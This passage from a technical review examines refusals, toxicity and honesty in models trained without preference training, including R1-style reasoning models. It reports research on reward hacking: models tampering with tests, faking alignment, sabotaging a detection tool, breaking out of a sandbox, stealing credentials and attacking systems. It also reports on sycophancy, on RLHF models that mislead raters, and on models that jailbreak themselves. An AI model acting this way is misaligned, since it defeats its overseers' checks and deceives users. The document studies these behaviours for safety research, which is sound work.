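The volunteers judged the posts and never rated the hints, so their decisions are not preference labels. Ordinary human feedback might not have worked as well. Shu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave the worst ratings to the form of decision support that helped them most. It is also unclear how much the participants in their own study understood. The wording of a hint can give away the answer, since "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests that a machine wrote the post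 and "informal emotive language" suggests that a person did. Training may simply have produced hints that better signal the model's verdict.

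## Refusals, honesty and safety without preference training

A clear and correct answer can still do harm, for example by helping someone commit fraud. Developers rely on example answers and preference training to teach a model to refuse such requests, avoid hateful language and tell the truth. A model trained without these stages isn't taught this behaviour directly, but it may have learned some of it from its pretraining text. It also avoids some bad habits that models learn from human ratings.

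### Toxicity and refusals in base models

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompts that tend to produce toxic text also asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the two models did about equally well, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more of it than GPT-3. Its training had mainly made it better at doing what the prompt asked. The gain in honesty was clearer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

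Refusals depend less on tuning than researchers used to assume. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) describes a test of three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) on 100 harmful instructions. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average the base models refused 48% of the instructions, and their chat versions refused 90%. According to a summary of the post, both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

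One explanation is that the base models' training data included ChatGPT refusals from the web, since Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT. Readers of the post added that Qwen 1.5's pretraining may have included instruction data, as Qwen2's did, and that Google had removed unsafe text from Gemma 2's data.

Base models can refuse harmful instructions without training on text from chat assistants. Meta collected LLaMA 1's pretraining text before ChatGPT came out, and LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful instructions. Its refusals were short and blunt, and many were claims not to understand the request or not to know how to help, which are common on the internet. Text from chat assistants probably does explain why newer base models refuse in the polite style of a chatbot.

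Evidence from the models' activations supports the same conclusion. In Qwen and Gemma, the researchers found a pattern of activations that distinguishes harmful from harmless instructions in the chat model. Adding this pattern to the base model's activations made it refuse over 88% of the harmful instructions, so tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1, the base and chat versions' patterns matched less well.

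A base model's refusals are fragile because they depend on which character it is predicting. Pythia 12B, an older base model with openly documented training data, refused 13% of the harmful instructions under a plain template and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. A developer could not rely on these refusals in a product, because users write much of the prompt.

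### Models trained on verifiable rewards

DeepSeek's safety comparison on six public benchmarks includes R1 and V3 but not R1-Zero, and outside researchers have mostly tested R1 and the smaller models distilled from it. The closest substitutes for R1-Zero are the models that Zeng and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5 by the same method.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested two of these, along with models with other kinds of reasoning training. The table shows how often a classifier judged each model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests to be harmful.

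| Starting model | Reasoning training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, base | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
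| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | Fine-tuning on traces (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | Fine-tuning on traces (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The first row is the best available estimate of how R1-Zero-style training affects safety, and the change is within the margin of error. The trained model gave about twice as many harmful answers as the chat version of the same base model. On 178 requests for hate speech the gap was smaller, at 17% for the trained model and 10% for the chat version. Part of the gap comes from the lack of example answers in training rather than the lack of preference labels. The test may also understate the gap, because Cho and colleagues used a plain prompt instead of the format the chat models had learned.

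Pretraining mattered more than either. Qwen2.5-Math gave harmful answers more than twice as often as the general base model.

Cho and colleagues conclude that training with verifiable rewards preserves safety, because the rate of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, while fine-tuning on reasoning traces raised it by 25. But in the 32-billion-parameter chat model, training with verifiable rewards raised the rate from 9.9% to 15.7%. That increase is well outside the margin of error, although the model showed no clear change on four smaller sets of requests.

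They also offer a proof. For a given request, let s be the chance that a certain kind of response is safe and g the chance that it earns the reward. If training reaches the best possible value of its goal, the share of safe responses changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

with the covariance and the average taken over the reference copy's responses. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

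This is little help in judging the practical risk. The proof treats each request separately, but all requests share the model's parameters, so training on algebra could still affect an answer about fraud. The paper's worst-case limit is also too loose to be informative. If training raises the share of correct responses from 20% to nearly 100%, the limit allows the safety score to change by as much as 2, although the score only runs from 0 to 1.

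### Tests of R1

R1 is different because DeepSeek trained it for safety. The last stage of training used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, each with a response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. *DeepSeek-R1* rates the model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, R1 scored 35 out of 100 for safety and V3 scored 67. R1's score rose to 58 when DeepSeek hid the reasoning trace and scored only the answer, because much of the unsafe content was in the trace. An external filter, which has V3 review suspicious conversations, raised R1's score to 89, or 96 with the trace hidden. DeepSeek blames the low scores on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics.

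Copyright is only part of the explanation. Marjanović and colleagues found R1 significantly less safe than V3 in some categories, including chemical and biological weapons, and R1 responded harmfully to 58.8% of requests for misinformation. However, *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) reports that on a Chinese test, R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions and V3 about 60%, and both gave harmful answers in less than 1% of cases. V3 also had preference training, so none of these comparisons measures the effect of leaving it out.

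The distilled models come closer to that. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller models on R1's training examples, with no safety reward. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models on 310 requests that violate common usage policies. R1 responded safely to 84.7% of them, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek built on a Qwen base model, to 50.5%. Size probably explains part of this difference, since the smallest distilled model responded safely to only 19.2%.

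Two other reasoning models in the test were the same size as the 32-billion-parameter one, but their developers had started from Qwen's preference-trained chat version. QwQ-32B-Preview responded safely to 97.1% of the requests, but Sky-T1 to only 51.4%. Earlier preference training evidently doesn't ensure that a model stays safe after further training.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

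The s1.1 model in the table above learned from only about 1,000 worked solutions to science, mathematics and logic problems. None of them taught it to help with crimes. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of this training and how much accuracy the model lost when they were undone. They fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 refusals, using either direct refusals after a short, fixed reasoning trace or responses from the SafeChain dataset that reason at length first. Accuracy is the average score on AIME, GPQA and MATH-500.

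| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1) | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Then 1,000 direct refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| Then 1,000 SafeChain examples | 30.8% | 56.3% |

The direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training, probably because it learned from the fixed traces to stop thinking early. SafeChain's examples lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

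Jiang and colleagues reported that training on SafeChain preserves performance on six reasoning benchmarks. This can be reconciled with Huang and colleagues' results, because the model distilled from R1 that they trained on SafeChain lost only one point on GPQA. A distilled R1 model had written the SafeChain traces, so they resembled what this model already produced. But the training also reduced the model's share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

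Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, avoided the trade-off by training for safety and reasoning together. They added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to s1.1's original training data and repeated the fine-tuning from a 7-billion-parameter version of the chat model. The new model refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. The loss of reasoning ability in Huang and colleagues' experiment therefore seems to come from adding safety in a later round of training, which overwrites part of what the model has learned.

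Yong and Bach also studied why refusals weaken. They found that the models could still recognise harmful requests, correctly labelling 95 to 99% of them as unsafe when asked to classify them. But in their reasoning traces, the models often invented an innocent purpose for the request and then helped. When the researchers replaced the sentence stating that purpose with a neutral one, the internal signs of growing willingness to comply disappeared. This also explains why Jiang and colleagues found that R1 models are safer when they answer without reasoning.

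Yong and Bach saw the problem beyond fine-tuned models, in two that they list as trained only by reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict Cho and colleagues. But one of the two, from Nvidia, started from a model distilled from R1, so it may have inherited the weakness. The studies also set different thresholds for unsafe answers. Yong and Bach counted an answer as unsafe from the second level of a five-level scale, while Cho and colleagues used a classifier for unambiguous harm.

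Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which tests of mathematics can miss. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes two safety methods applied to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 1.6% to 36.4% with the first method and 41.2% with the second. The first method used the full set of 1,000 examples from which Yong and Bach drew their 50.

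None of these repairs needed preference labels, and some needed no example answers either. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a safety reward that a program can check. The model became much harder to trick into harmful answers, and it refused fewer harmless requests as training went on. A program can check whether the model refused, but someone still has to decide which requests it should refuse.

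### Misconduct learned from flawed rewards

Reward hacking, seen with R1's helpfulness reward, can also occur with verifiable rewards if the program that checks the answers has a flaw. A model that writes code may pass by tampering with the tests, and training then reinforces the cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways too. They took a pretrained model, told it about several ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through made-up documents added to its training, and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic uses for Claude. The model learned to cheat. In tests unrelated to cheating on code, it also pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users. When given work on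 a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time.

Later preference training on ordinary chat prompts restored good behaviour in conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it acted on its own with software tools. Preference training on a wider variety of situations did work, as did preventing the cheating or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This last approach apparently stopped the model from associating cheating with bad character in general.

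Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Both Olmo 3 models, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, learned to cheat after reading made-up documents about it. They then misbehaved in 6 to 13% of cases on average. Most of the misbehavior came from one test of whether a model will frame a colleague, which the worst model did 65% of the time. But the smaller Olmo model also got somewhat worse when it had no opportunity to cheat, so only the larger one showed a clear effect of cheating.

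Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to almost no other kinds of misbehavior. They let two large open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, discover for themselves the flaws in a varied set of these tasks. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models cheated more in new settings, but neither did worse on tests of sabotage, deception or general character.

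The clearest spread occurred in models without earlier preference training, while GPT-OSS and Kimi had finished their developers' full training. Preference training may have protected them, but other explanations are possible. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the made-up documents in the other studies taught the models to see cheating as a sign of bad character. Fine-tuning on bad examples could also make both GPT-OSS and Kimi broadly misaligned, so their earlier training had not fully protected them.

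In a larger experiment at Anthropic, misbehaviour spread more narrowly but was more dangerous. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew were flawed. In simulated security exercises, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answer key. It also gave dangerous biological advice when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack.

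The same model behaved well in tests without a visible grader, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research, so ordinary safety tests would have missed the problem. This has also happened outside the laboratory. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment, and it says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

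All of these experiments used coding tasks, where a model can tamper with the checks. Most of R1-Zero's problems had answer keys, and a model can't alter a key it never sees. The model can still guess or reach the right answer through bad reasoning, but nobody has shown that this leads to wider misconduct.

Golechha and colleagues also noticed that when the penalty for drifting from a reference copy was stronger (β = 0.02), a model more often wrote an honest attempt in its trace and then cheated anyway. Yudelson and Ivanov used no penalty, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The penalty keeps a trace close to ordinary language, but it may therefore also make the trace less faithful.

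### Agreement and persuasive errors

Human feedback can reward wrong answers because people sometimes prefer them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had the reward model used to train Claude 2 compare replies to users who believed common misconceptions. It scored a well-written reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable reply above a detailed and helpful correction 45% of the time. Human judges also sometimes preferred the agreeable reply to a truthful one.

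Sycophancy doesn't come only from preference training. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy then increased. R1-Zero-style training rewards answers for matching an answer key, not for agreeing with the user, so it should not make a model more sycophantic. But it wouldn't remove what a base model has learned from flattering text.

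Users still prefer answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company that trains on such ratings will get a more flattering model unless it corrects for this preference.

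Preference training can also make errors harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After preference training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. The researchers used a standard method, which rewarded answers that convinced the raters, and had not set out to train a deceptive model.

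Rewarding correct answers doesn't solve this problem for the reader, as Kirchner and colleagues' contractors found. But the model in that experiment was right much more often by the end, whereas Wen and colleagues' models had only become more convincing.
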